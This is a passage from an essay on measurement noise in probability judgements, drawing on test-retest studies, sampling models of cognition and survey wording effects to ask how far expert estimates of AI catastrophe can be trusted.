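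Some researchers looked for systematic changes by fitting a regression line that predicts people's second answers from their first. Noise alone produces a slope below 1, even if nobody's true score has moved, so such a slope doesn't by itself show that people have moved towards the middle of the scale. Curley and Golden (1996), in *Improved test-retest reliability criteria as applied to probability assessments*, recommend testing directly for shifts in the mean or median and in the variance.

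In their own data on probability judgments, shifts in the centre of the answers were about 2.5 times as likely as shifts in their spread. The spread tended to narrow in the early sessions. The shifts in the centre favoured neither direction, whereas the answers of Whitcomb's students drifted slightly downward. Shifts without a common direction are easy to overlook in a survey, because the overall average may barely change if some people's answers rise while other people's fall. These shifts also produce correlated errors in a person's answers to different questions.

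Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni (2026), in *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning*, reanalysed data from 100 people who solved 64 syllogisms twice, a week apart and without feedback. They measured the distance between two sets of answers, giving more weight to larger logical differences. The average distance between one person's first set and a different person's second set was 11.48 units. The distance between two sets from the same person was 2.44 units less, or about 9.0, which is only about a fifth smaller.

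Some of the remaining distance was not noise, because many people reasoned better the second time. Bombach and colleagues also found that people were less likely to repeat a correct answer on the retest if it was out of line with their answers to similar problems. Syllogisms have right answers and the participants did not state probabilities, so these effects may differ in size for forecasts. The same comparison would still work for forecasts, though. If an expert's second estimate is no closer to the first than a colleague's estimate is, a reader has little reason to treat the number as that expert's own opinion.

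### Chances of survival

Household surveys have asked for probabilities for decades, often about how long people expect to live. These questions have more in common with forecasts of catastrophe than general-knowledge questions do, because respondents cannot already know the answer. De Bresser (2019), in *Measuring Subjective Survival Expectations*, compared two surveys of the same Dutch panel. Most members answered both in June of 2011 and 2012, with a median gap of one week between them. In one survey, people typed their chance of living to a given age as a percentage from 0 to 100, and in the other they picked a whole number from 0 to 10. This produced 4,062 pairs of probabilities.

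| Chance of living to | Mean, 0–100 scale | Mean, 0–10 scale (as a percentage) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (men) | 65.3% | 68.0% | 0.66 |
| 80 (men) | 52.7% | 55.7% | 0.68 |
| 85 (men) | 40.9% | 52.5% | 0.58 |
| 90 (men) | 26.4% | 38.5% | 0.55 |
| 75 (women) | 65.8% | 67.5% | 0.56 |
| 80 (women) | 55.1% | 57.0% | 0.56 |
| 85 (women) | 44.5% | 54.0% | 0.61 |
| 90 (women) | 29.7% | 39.5% | 0.53 |

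Correlation alone doesn't show whether the average answer changed. The women's answers for age 85 had the highest correlation of the four pairs for women, yet the average answer was 9.5 percentage points higher on the 0–10 scale. Most of the panel members who answered about ages 85 and 90 were over 65. *Test-retest reliability of subjective survival expectations*, an earlier version of the same research, treats the larger gaps and weaker correlations in this age group as a reason to question the quality of older people's answers.

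Only about a fifth of the pairs were identical. The coarser scale explains some of the mismatches, since someone who types 63% in one survey cannot pick 6.3 in the other. But counting answers within 5 points of each other as matches raises the share only to between 24% and 37%, depending on the target age. De Bresser gets matches in 61% to 77% of pairs only by assuming that people rounded as much as their answers allow. Under that assumption, 55% and 100% count as a match, because 100% could be rounded from anything from 50% upwards.

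The table's figures also give a rough estimate of the noise in a single answer. For men's chances of living to 80, the standard deviations were 24.9 points on one scale and 22.7 on the other. If the rank correlation of 0.68 is close to the ordinary correlation, the difference between a man's two answers had a standard deviation of about 19 points. Dividing by √2 gives a standard error of measurement of about 13.5 points. Rounding to the nearest 10 would add errors with a standard deviation of only 2.9 points, so the coarseness of the 0–10 scale cannot be the main source of the noise.

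New information does not seem to explain the differences either. Answers matched no more often when the surveys were less than a week apart, or when people rated their health the same in both. The length of the gap between surveys also did not predict the size of the difference. De Bresser concludes that the differences probably reflect measurement error rather than changed expectations. This is good evidence of occasion noise in a forecast, although the change of scale may have affected some people more than others.

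The panel did much better on coherence. In at least 98% of the complete sets of answers in each survey, the chance of reaching a later age was never higher than the chance of reaching an earlier one. People can evidently give coherent answers in one survey and still give different numbers in the next.

People can also repeat a number without having thought about it, such as 50% whenever they have no idea. About 15% of the answers in each survey were exactly 50%. De Bresser found two reasons to take most of these answers seriously: they were most common in questions about the ages around which people tend to die, and only 3% to 4% of people answered 50% throughout.

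The averages were sometimes much steadier than individual answers. Women's mean estimate of their chance of living to 80 differed by 1.9 points between the surveys. Judged by official life tables, which gave these women a 73.7% chance, both means were also far off.

De Bresser then fitted a survival curve to all of each person's answers, which lets some of the errors cancel. The model separates a lasting component, which makes someone more or less optimistic in every year, from a component specific to each year's survey. The lasting components correlated at 0.8 to 0.9 between the two scales, and the year-specific ones correlated less. Differences between panel members are therefore more reliable than changes in one member's answers from 2011 to 2012. Tracking a single forecaster's estimate of AI catastrophe over time is a comparison of the second, less reliable kind.

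These errors can affect decisions. When de Bresser used the two sets of answers in a model of how people save and work, the predictions of median wealth after age 65 differed by about 30%. Allowing for rounding removed much of that gap.

### Experts

Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged realistic versions of the cases they meet at work more than once. The studies came mainly from medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources and business. Average reliability differed between fields, and also between experiments that repeated a case within one session and those that repeated it after a few days or several months.

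Remembering the first answer can inflate reliability measured within a session, and learning between sessions can lower reliability measured over months. Ashton judged the quality of the studies to be very uneven and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

A more recent study, *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), asked 38 specialists about patients who had died after cardiac arrest, in most cases because doctors had withdrawn life support. The specialists estimated the probability that each patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. As with many estimates of catastrophe, nobody can ever check these answers. At least a year later, long enough to make recall unlikely, the researchers showed the same specialists 34 randomly chosen cases again without telling them that the cases were repeats.

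The experts chose among seven levels, from no chance at all to more than 50%. The median difference between their two answers was zero levels, and the middle half of the differences ran from zero to one level. This is impressive after a year, but the scale made it easier. Over the whole study, the median answer was below 1%, and three quarters of answers were at or below the 1% to 5% level. Experts who ignored the patient's records and randomly picked the lowest level 40% of the time, the next 30%, the third 20% and the fourth 10% would choose the same level both times in 30% of cases and land within one level of their first answer in 70%.

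Kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for such coincidences:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If experts repeated their exact level in 60% of cases and chance agreement was 30%, kappa would be 0.43. When most answers fall into two or three categories, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be modest even if many answers are identical.

The experts seemed to agree with themselves better than with each other. In 46% of cases, the highest and lowest answers from different experts were at least two levels apart. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because three or four experts usually judged each case, and the range of several answers tends to be wider than the gap between two. The comparison still suggests that much of the disagreement between experts was stable.

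Elmer and colleagues tried other formats, including percentages, with seven experts before choosing the seven levels, partly because the experts used the levels more consistently. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* gives some support to that choice. In its two datasets, two seven-point rating scales had less random error than a probability scale from 0 to 100. They also had less method variance, which comes from how people use a scale rather than what they believe. A percentage may therefore contain noise that a simpler format would avoid, though a simpler format also hides small changes that matter.

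*Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* (Zondervan-Zwijnenburg, van de Schoot-Hubeek and colleagues, 2017) reports a far worse result from a much smaller group. Four behavioural scientists who worked with pupils with severe behavioural problems estimated how strongly IQ correlates with school performance at one Dutch school, separately for pupils with and without autism. Each marked a best estimate on a line and then arranged 20 stickers, each worth 5% of probability, to show how plausible other values were. Specialists in pulmonary hypertension had previously used the method to give fairly repeatable probabilities of patients' survival.

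The researchers sent the scientists the same questions again 4.5 months later, and three replied. For pupils with autism, the intraclass correlation between the original and repeated best estimates was 0.22, when 0.6 would have counted as moderate. For the other pupils it was −1.67. An intraclass correlation represents a share of variance, which cannot be negative, but its estimate can be. The calculation subtracts random variance from another variance, and in a tiny sample the random variance can be the larger of the two.

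One question asked for something close to a probability: in 100 random pairs of pupils without autism, how often would the pupil with the higher IQ also do better at school? At the meeting, two of the experts gave answers equivalent to 58 and 60 times out of 100. By post, both gave answers below 50, which would mean that pupils with higher IQs usually do worse. That contradicted their other answers, and they are at least as likely to have misread the question as to have changed their minds.

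With three respondents, the coefficient of 0.22 has an interval from −0.27 to 1.00, so it is compatible with both no reliability and perfect reliability. The experts also answered in different settings, first in a group with someone there to explain the questions, and later alone. Their later sticker distributions were similar to the originals, although one expert did not follow the instructions. The study is better evidence that experts need help with unfamiliar numerical questions than that their underlying opinions are unstable.

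### From general knowledge to unprecedented events

Whitcomb and colleagues were optimistic that experts would give repeatable probabilities, drawing on a review by Wallsten and Budescu that examined studies of experts separately from studies of other people. The argument for optimism is that if students can give fairly repeatable probabilities for questions they have never thought about, experts judging matters in their own field should do at least as well. The Dutch surveys support this a little, since university graduates gave consistent answers more often than people with the least schooling, by 5 to 8 points for the younger target ages. But education is not the same as expertise in a subject, and expertise may help less when the subject is an event that has never happened.

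General-knowledge questions are easier to answer consistently than questions about AI catastrophe because people know some of the answers, whereas no expert knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. A student who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will say 100% every time, and such answers lower the mean difference. If the students in Whitcomb's experiment had known a third of the answers, a mean difference of 0.08 over all questions would have meant 0.12 on the questions that required judgment.

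Wallsten and Budescu relate their findings to the idea that subjective probabilities are vague, meaning that a person has a range in mind rather than an exact number. The range is probably wider for an event without precedent, so the person could give more varied answers on different days without noticing any inconsistency. Survival estimates also suggest this, since the correlations were only 0.53 to 0.68 even though people can draw on life tables, their own health and the ages their parents reached. This evidence is indirect because the Dutch panel differed from the students in age, education and response format, any of which could explain the lower correlations.

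The size of the noise is even harder to transfer than the correlation. If the differences between the students' answers were roughly normally distributed, a mean absolute difference of 0.08 would imply a standard error of measurement of about 7 percentage points. An error that large makes no sense for a forecaster with a true score of 2%, so it needs to be converted to log-odds. At 75%, the middle of the half-range scale, 7 points is about 0.38 in log-odds. For Dutch men estimating their chance of living to 80, the 13.5 points is about 0.54.

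If a forecaster's true score for an AI catastrophe is 5%, noise in log-odds as large as the students' would put about two thirds of the forecaster's answers between 3.5% and 7.1%. Noise as large as the Dutch men's would widen that range to between 3.0% and 8.3%. These ranges assume that noise in log-odds is no greater for rare events than for likely ones. Neither study can test this, because the students could not give answers below 50% and the lowest average in the Dutch surveys was 26%.

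The cardiac-arrest experts worked mostly with small probabilities, but their scale was too coarse to show how much their judgments changed in log-odds. An expert who moved up one level from the category for 1% or less might have gone from 0.9% to 1.1%, a change of 0.2 in log-odds, or from 0.5% to 3%, a change of 1.8.

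## Why does the same person give different numbers?

One explanation is that people answer a probability question by thinking of a few cases and reporting how often the event happens in them. Someone asked about the chance of rain might recall ten similar days, remember rain on three of them and say 30%. A week later, having learned nothing new about the weather, the same person might recall ten other days, with rain on five, and say 50%.

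Let p be the share of rainy days among all the days the person could recall, and N the number they actually recall. Their answers then average p, with a variance of

p(1 − p)/N.

For a probability (p) of 30% and 10 recalled days (N), the variance is 0.021, so the standard deviation is 14 percentage points. Recalling 40 days would halve the standard deviation to 7 points. Answers should also vary most around 50% and least near 0% and 100%. The Dutch men's estimates of their chance of living to 80 had a standard error of about 13.5 points, which the formula gives for roughly a dozen recalled cases.

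In this account, the noise arises in the thinking itself. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Noise in Cognition*, review evidence that slips in reporting a stable opinion are not the main cause. When people choose twice between two gambles of similar expected value, they switch about a quarter of the time. When one gamble was plainly better, they were inconsistent only about 2% and 5% of the time in two experiments. Slips of the finger would be just as common in the easy choices as in the hard ones.

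### Misread cases or a cautious adjustment

People's answers tend to lie too close to 50%, a pattern psychologists call conservatism. If people simply reported the proportion they found, their answers would be correct on average, at least about the contents of their own memory. Two rival models explain why they aren't.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed the model called Probability Theory plus Noise. A person checks each remembered case for the event and misreads it with a small probability d. A case can count as an occurrence because the event happened and the person read it correctly, which has probability p(1 − d), or because it did not happen and they misread it, which has probability (1 − p)d. Adding these gives an average answer of

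(1 − 2d)p + d.

With p and d both at 5%, the average answer is 9.5%. Misreading raises the average because 19 out of 20 cases are non-occurrences, so far more cases can be misread as occurrences than the reverse. In the original model, people count every case in memory, and misreading is the only source of noise. *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which people read only N cases, so the choice of cases adds noise too.

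The other model is the Bayesian sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater published in 2020. Here people read each case correctly but do not take a small sample at face value. Someone who draws one red ball from an urn would be rash to conclude that every ball in it is red. So people behave as if they had also seen b extra occurrences and b extra non-occurrences. If the event occurs in S of the N cases, they answer

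(S + b)/(N + 2b).

With b = 1, a single red ball leads to an answer of 2/3, or 67%. If we write d for b/(N + 2b), the average answer is again (1 − 2d)p + d, the same as if people had misread some cases. So for most questions, we cannot tell from average answers which model is right.

### How the variance separates the models

Sundh and colleagues separated the models by looking at how much the answers vary. Take an event that occurs in none of the cases a person could recall, and let d be 5% in both models. A person who misreads cases will often answer 0%, but sometimes 10% or 20%. A person who adjusts will find no occurrences every time, make the same adjustment every time and always answer 5%. Both people average 5%, but only the answers of the one who misreads vary. More generally, if M is a person's mean answer to a question, the variance of their answers is

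- M(1 − M)/N under Probability Theory plus Noise;
- M(1 − M)/N − d(1 − d)/N under the Bayesian sampler.

Sundh and colleagues plotted the variance of repeated answers against M(1 − M) and fitted a straight line. In both models the slope is 1/N, so it gives an estimate of N, the number of cases. The line should pass through zero if people misread cases and start below zero if they adjust. If people had fixed opinions and added the same amount of random error to every answer, the line would be flat and above zero.

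The data came from four experiments in which participants answered each question three times in a 30- to 40-minute session. Three experiments asked about the weather on a random day in England. The fourth, in spring 2021, asked about future events, such as an early general election in the UK or a second term for Joe Biden.

| Questions | Participants | Estimated N | Estimated b | Answer if no occurrence comes to mind |
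|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy, frosty, normal or typical weather | 59 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 7.6% |
| Cold, rainy, windy, cloudy, warm or snowy weather | 84 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 4.7% |
| Snowy, stormy, thundery, humid, mild or foggy weather | 69 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 8.0% |
| Future events | 111 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 4.1% |

In all four experiments the line started below zero, which favours the Bayesian sampler. People seemed to rely on only three to seven cases per answer. An earlier conference paper, *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?*, also estimated fewer than ten, whichever model it assumed. People may think of more cases than this if each one resembles the last, because ten similar cases can provide as little information as three independent ones.

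The evidence is much stronger for groups than for individuals. Fewer than a quarter of the 323 participants had a line that started significantly below zero, though simulations suggest that three repetitions are too few to detect most people's adjustments. The method also cannot rule out that people both adjust and misread cases, because misreading does not change the relation between M and the variance.

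A model with normally distributed noise in log-odds also produces a line that starts below zero if the noise has a standard deviation above about 0.8. Noise of 0.8 would give answers centred on 50% a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The fitted lines imply between 17 and 26 points, so this explanation is plausible for these participants. Sundh and colleagues prefer the Bayesian sampler because it implies the pattern at any noise level.

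### Sampling a rare event

Rare events are hard to estimate from a handful of cases. If an event has a 5% chance of occurring in each case and a person thinks of ten cases, the chance that it occurs in none of them is about 60% (0.95^10).

| Occurrences in ten cases | Chance of this | Unadjusted answer | Answer with b = 0.29 | Answer with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 2.7% | 8.3% |
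| 1 | 32% | 10% | 12.2% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 7% | 20% | 21.6% | 25.0% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 30% or more | 31% or more | 33% or more |

With b = 1, which assumes beforehand that all probabilities are equally likely, the lowest possible answer is 8.3%, so the person can never give the correct answer of 5%. Their answers average 12.5%. With b = 0.29, the value estimated for future events, the average is 7.5%, but one extra occurrence raises the answer from 2.7% to 12.2%. Thinking of a few more cases would not solve the problem for rarer events, because a person would need to think of about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of including even one occurrence of a 1% event.

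Applying any of this to AI catastrophe is an inference, because nobody has past cases to recall. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI-caused extinction is so unlike anything in the past that inductive methods cannot produce odds for it. People would have to imagine possible futures instead. The experiment on future events gives some reason to think that people treat imagined cases much like remembered ones, but it involved early elections, which have plenty of precedents.

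Without precedents, people have to rely on analogies, and different analogies lead to very different numbers. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects comparisons that people have used for superhuman AI, including the impact of human intelligence, corporations and current AI systems. Depending on how one interprets and combines them, they give a starting probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that such an AI causes human extinction by 2070. An expert who thinks of corporations in March and of human intelligence in April could give two very different answers, despite knowing about both comparisons all along.

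The sampling models can't fully explain experts' estimates. Participants in the four experiments would have answered between 4% and 8% if no occurrence came to mind, whereas the median LEAP expert gave 0.08% for a catastrophe by 2030 under slow AI progress. Experts must reach such a number in some other way, perhaps by multiplying the probabilities of several steps or by comparing the risk with a rare event whose frequency they know. The models may apply better to people who have never worked out a number. If so, some of those who answer 5% may have imagined a few futures, none of which included a catastrophe.

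### Small probabilities on two scales

Noise of one unit in log-odds moves an answer of 1% up to 2.7% or down to 0.37%. A precaution that would prevent the event is worth nearly three times as much at 2.7% as at 1%, even though the two answers differ by only 1.7 percentage points.

The upward change is larger than the downward one, so noise that is symmetric in log-odds raises the average probability. The average of 2.7% and 0.37%, for example, is 1.5%. If a person's answers are normally distributed in log-odds around 1%, their median answer is 1%, but their mean answer is about 1.6% with a standard deviation of 1 and 1.13% with a standard deviation of 0.5. A person's true score, the average of their answers, therefore depends on whether we average probabilities or log-odds. For the same reason, a survey that reports mean probabilities will show a higher risk than one that reports medians,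 even if its respondents don't tend to exaggerate.

Retest studies have not shown whether noise in log-odds is greater for rare events than for likely ones. In the Bayesian sampler, it can be greater for rare events. With ten cases and b = 0.29, lowering p from 50% to 5% reduces the standard deviation of a person's answers from 15 percentage points to 6.5, but raises it from 0.67 to 0.89 in log-odds. At p = 1%, the standard deviation in log-odds drops to 0.48, because nine answers out of ten are the lowest possible one, 2.7%. A person like this could give the same answer for months and then say 12% for no apparent reason.

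### Order, mood and rounding

Earlier questions, as well as chance, can affect which cases come to mind. Sundh and colleagues give the example of a survey that asks separately whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore are honest. The share of people who say yes depends on which question comes first. The simple sampling models cannot explain this because they assume people draw fresh cases for every question. Costello and Watts later extended their model to let earlier questions influence which cases people draw. An expert who has just answered a question about engineered pathogens might find an AI catastrophe easier to imagine than one who has just answered a question about spam filters. Mood could have a similar effect if gloomy people think of disasters more readily, but the four experiments did not measure it.

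Successive answers may also resemble each other. Sanborn and colleagues describe a task in which people tried to press a key every three seconds, a thousand times, without feedback. Their timing drifted, so presses close together had similar errors. Most changes from one press to the next were small, but a few were far larger than would be expected under a normal distribution. Forecasts made months apart are very different from keypresses made seconds apart, but if forecasts behaved similarly, two answers from one sitting would agree more closely than two answers from different months. An occasional large jump would also be weaker evidence that someone had changed their mind than calculations assuming a normal distribution suggest.

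Rounding can hide noise or enlarge it. Suppose an expert's unrounded estimate moves from 7% to 8% in a month, a change of 0.14 in log-odds. If they answer in multiples of five, they will say 5% and then 10%, a change of 0.75. A colleague whose estimate moves from 8% to 12% will say 10% both times. Rounding to whole percentages does the same to estimates below 1%, since 0.4% becomes 0% and 0.6% becomes 1%. An answer of 0% has no finite log-odds, so a researcher analysing changes on that scale must drop it or replace it with an arbitrary small number.

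### Wording

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, deliberately varies its wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey randomly gives each respondent one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part, the medians were:

- 5% for the probability that future AI advances cause this outcome;
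- 10% for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it;
- 5% for the probability that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years.

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so a consistent person cannot think extinction from loss of control is more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But different people answered each version of the question, so no respondent contradicted themselves, and the difference between the groups is not noise within a person. The random wording can still mislead anyone tracking individuals over time, because someone who took the survey in two different years could have received a different question each time and seem to have changed their mind.

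The wording effect may also be smaller than it looks. Many people answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a small share of respondents give higher answers. The direction of the difference fits the sampling account, since a question that mentions loss of control gives people a specific scenario to imagine.

Every respondent also answered a question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and the median answer was 5%. AI Impacts concludes that a median of at least 5% holds across wordings, but acknowledges that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when the framing changes. Both can be true because opposite shifts in different people's answers may barely move the median.

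Splitting a question into parts can predictably raise the total estimate. In Costello and Watts's model, each answer about an unlikely event has an upward error of nearly d. If people judge n mutually exclusive parts of an event separately, their answers will therefore add up to an average of (n − 1)d more than their answer for the whole event. With d at 5%, a survey that asked separately about four mutually exclusive routes to an AI catastrophe would get a total 15 percentage points higher than one that asked about all four together. The Bayesian sampler implies the same excess because it predicts the same average answers.

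People can also interpret the same words differently at different times. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI". One day a panellist might count a pandemic that terrorists started with an AI's help, and another day they might exclude it. *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* argues that respondents probably misread a different LEAP question, on AI progress, because it was long and complex. Their answers may have mixed their beliefs about AI progress with those about how accurate a panel would be. The LEAP team corrected its description of the question but maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings.

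### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known effect of question format on estimates of AI catastrophe comes from a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described it in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute asked several hundred people recruited online for probabilities. Their medians were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

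The institute then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. This time they had to answer in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million. The AI median fell by a factor of 600,000, or 13.3 in log-odds.

This suggests that many of these people had no settled number in mind. Random noise cannot explain it, because noise would not push most people's answers in the same direction. It also isn't strictly occasion noise, because the second question differed slightly from the first. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. In later work it removed the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest one left. Karger told Rodriguez that these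 people might be badly miscalibrated, or might just have been trying to say that the risk was very low.

Research on how people read risks suggests that the format itself had some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5%", so someone who wants to express a given amount of worry might choose a smaller probability when answering in the "1 in X" form. But that research concerns readers rather than forecasters, and nothing in it suggests an effect as large as a factor of 600,000.

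AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents say 5% when they mean something tiny. A person whose real estimate is 0.0001% would naturally enter 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express tiny numbers. It also notes that the public survey is the only known case of such a large effect, and that answers in the new format might be no more reliable than the originals.

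This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation. It is weaker against the Bayesian sampler, in which a person who imagines no catastrophe may still answer 4% or more. But that would not account for the many answers above 10%. The obvious test is to repeat the comparison with experts and superforecasters, which the institute had not done when Karger gave the interview.

Reference probabilities can also make an estimate more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate a person's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting in the United States. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, then heard the figure for lightning and changed the estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at about 1 in 50,000. This change was learning rather than noise, because the lightning figure was relevant to the question. It is much less clear whether that figure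 is as relevant to extinction by AI.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used a more careful design to compare two formats within the same person. In one format, people give the probability that a quantity will fall below a stated value. In the other, they give the value that matches a stated probability. The 1,147 participants answered some of the same questions in the first and last of five forecasting surveys, switching formats between the two. Because the order of the formats varied between people, such a design can separate the average effects of format and time. To separate one person's reaction to a format from that person's noise, researchers would also need repeated answers in the same format.

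### Can noise be useful?

Sanborn and colleagues argue that noise may be an essential part of good reasoning. No brain could calculate the probability of every possible explanation or outcome at once. It can instead consider one possibility, move at random to another, and spend more time on the more likely ones. They compare this to looking for the highest point in a landscape in the dark. Someone who only walks uphill will get stuck on the first hill, but sometimes stepping downhill or making a long jump may lead to a higher one.

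Considering many possibilities also helps when each is unlikely but they all call for the same action. In their example, a driver who sees a flock of geese crossing the road is unlikely to hit any particular goose but should still stop. Similarly, an expert who considers only the most likely future might overlook a dozen unlikely routes to an AI catastrophe that together deserve attention.

Sundh and colleagues cite research showing that when each sample takes time or effort, the best strategy is to draw only a few. The adjustment towards 50% improves people's average accuracy across many questions but makes their answers less coherent.

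Sanborn and colleagues accept that noise does harm elsewhere, such as when a driver has to press the right pedal. Their main evidence that noise is useful in thinking is that sampling algorithms reproduce the patterns in people's errors. That is evidence that people think by sampling, but it doesn't show that the brain evolved to be noisy because noise helps. Noisy neurons might make exact calculation impossible, and sampling might be the best a brain can do with them.

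The argument also depends on how much the person thinking benefits from a better estimate. A rough estimate of the chance of rain is good enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, so more thought would be a waste of time. A respondent is barely affected by giving a poor estimate of AI catastrophe, and so has little reason to think about it any longer than about rain, even if a government later relies on the answer. Considering different possibilities on different days can improve an expert's estimate, but only if the expert combines the results, for instance by averaging their answers. A survey that asks only once gets an answer based on whichever possibilities came to mind that day.

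## How can noise be told apart from a real change of mind?

When a researcher's estimate goes from 5% in March to 12% in April, we can't tell from the two answers alone whether the researcher learned something or just thought of different futures. A survey could ask again after a few days, before much new evidence has arrived, but the researcher may then remember saying 5% and repeat it. After a year the memory will have faded, but the evidence may have changed.

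Remembering earlier answers raises a retest correlation, while real changes of mind lower it. If a panel's answers have a reliability of 0.6, the correlation after three days would be 0.80 if memory made the errors correlate at 0.5. After a year, it would be 0.42 if the errors were no longer correlated and the true scores at the two dates correlated at 0.7. *On the Unreliability of Test-Retest Reliability* finds the same two distortions in simulated data and concludes that even slight departures from ideal conditions can make the test-retest coefficient seriously inaccurate.

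Researchers cannot tell from a single correlation how much of the difference between two rounds of estimates is noise and how much is a real change of mind. They also need something else, such as a third round of questions, a rule about how far beliefs should move, or other forecasters' answers.

### Asking three times

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise proposed a method for separating noise from real change, which needs three waves of the same survey. Real change accumulates, so if people's views drift, their answers in waves 1 and 3 will be less strongly correlated than their answers in neighbouring waves. Noise weakens all three correlations equally, however far apart the waves are.

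Let R be the reliability of the answers, and let s₁₂ and s₂₃ be the correlations between true scores in neighbouring waves. The observed correlations are

- r₁₂ = R × s₁₂
- r₂₃ = R × s₂₃
- r₁₃ = R × s₁₂ × s₂₃

The product r₁₂ × r₂₃ contains R twice, and r₁₃ contains it once. Dividing one by the other therefore leaves

R = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃.

Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) works through an example with a reliability of 0.8 and stabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The observed correlations are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.256, and the formula recovers the reliability, since 0.64 × 0.32 / 0.256 = 0.8. Someone with data from only the last two waves might mistake the correlation of 0.32 for the reliability and dismiss the answers as mostly noise.

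To illustrate the method with probability judgments, we can treat the mean correlations from Whitcomb's experiment with students as r₁₂ (0.741), r₂₃ (0.737) and r₁₃ (0.694). Reliability is then about 0.787, and the stability of true scores from the first session to the third is 0.694/0.787, or about 0.88. These figures are not estimates for the students themselves, because the three correlations belong to different response formats rather than to different pairs of sessions, and each is an average of many people's separate correlations. There is also little reason to expect that the students' beliefs about general knowledge drifted much in a few weeks.

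The method lets researchers space the waves months apart, so that people forget their answers, without counting every change of mind as noise. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied it to 265 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was 0.92 for facts, such as age or education, 0.71 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. An estimate of AI catastrophe is closer to a belief than to a fact about oneself, so a reliability of around 0.7 would be unsurprising.

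The formula assumes that reliability is the same in every wave. If it isn't, the result is the reliability of the middle wave. The errors must also be unrelated across waves, so the estimate can still be wrong if people remember their earlier answers. Finally, the formula assumes that true scores in wave 1 affect those in wave 3 only through wave 2, and this assumption fails most easily. Hout and Hastings suspect that it failed for employment during the recession, because someone who had a job in 2006 and lost it by 2008 was probably more likely to be working again in 2010 than someone who had no job in either year.

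Experts' views on AI could break the rule in the same way. Suppose half the variance in their answers comes from a lasting outlook, 20% from well-founded reactions to current events that fade before the next wave, and 30% from noise. The first two make up the true score, so the actual reliability is 0.7. But only the lasting outlook carries over between waves, so all three correlations are 0.5. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.5 and a stability of 1, which treats the experts' temporary changes of mind as noise and makes their opinions look perfectly stable. Long (2025) raises a similar objection in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, arguing that this family of models can exaggerate the stability of media habits.

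Three-wave estimates can also have very large sampling variance, especially when true scores are unstable, according to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*. With 200 normally distributed respondents and a reliability of 0.7, the margin of error is about ±0.13 if the stability between neighbouring waves is 0.9, but about ±0.5 if the stability is 0.5. This happens because r₁₃ becomes small when views change quickly, and dividing by a small, uncertain number gives erratic results. Hout and Hastings obtained a reliability of 10.0 for a question about confidence in the executive branch of the US government, although no true reliability can exceed 1.

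### How far should beliefs move?

Another approach is to check whether someone's estimates move more than evidence could justify. The comparison is with a Bayesian, who revises probabilities by the rules of probability theory as evidence arrives. A Bayesian never expects their estimate to rise or fall on average, because if they did, they would change it immediately.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, derive a simple test from this property. They measure movement by the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian,

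expected total of (change in p)² = expected reduction in p(1 − p).

Let p be today's estimate and q tomorrow's, where q equals p on average. The expected squared change, the average of (q − p)², is then the average of q² minus p². The reduction in uncertainty is (p − p²) − (q − q²). The p and q terms cancel on average, so the expected reduction is also the average of q² minus p².

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with two coin tosses. Before the tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to 0%, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 0.1875, equal to the initial uncertainty.

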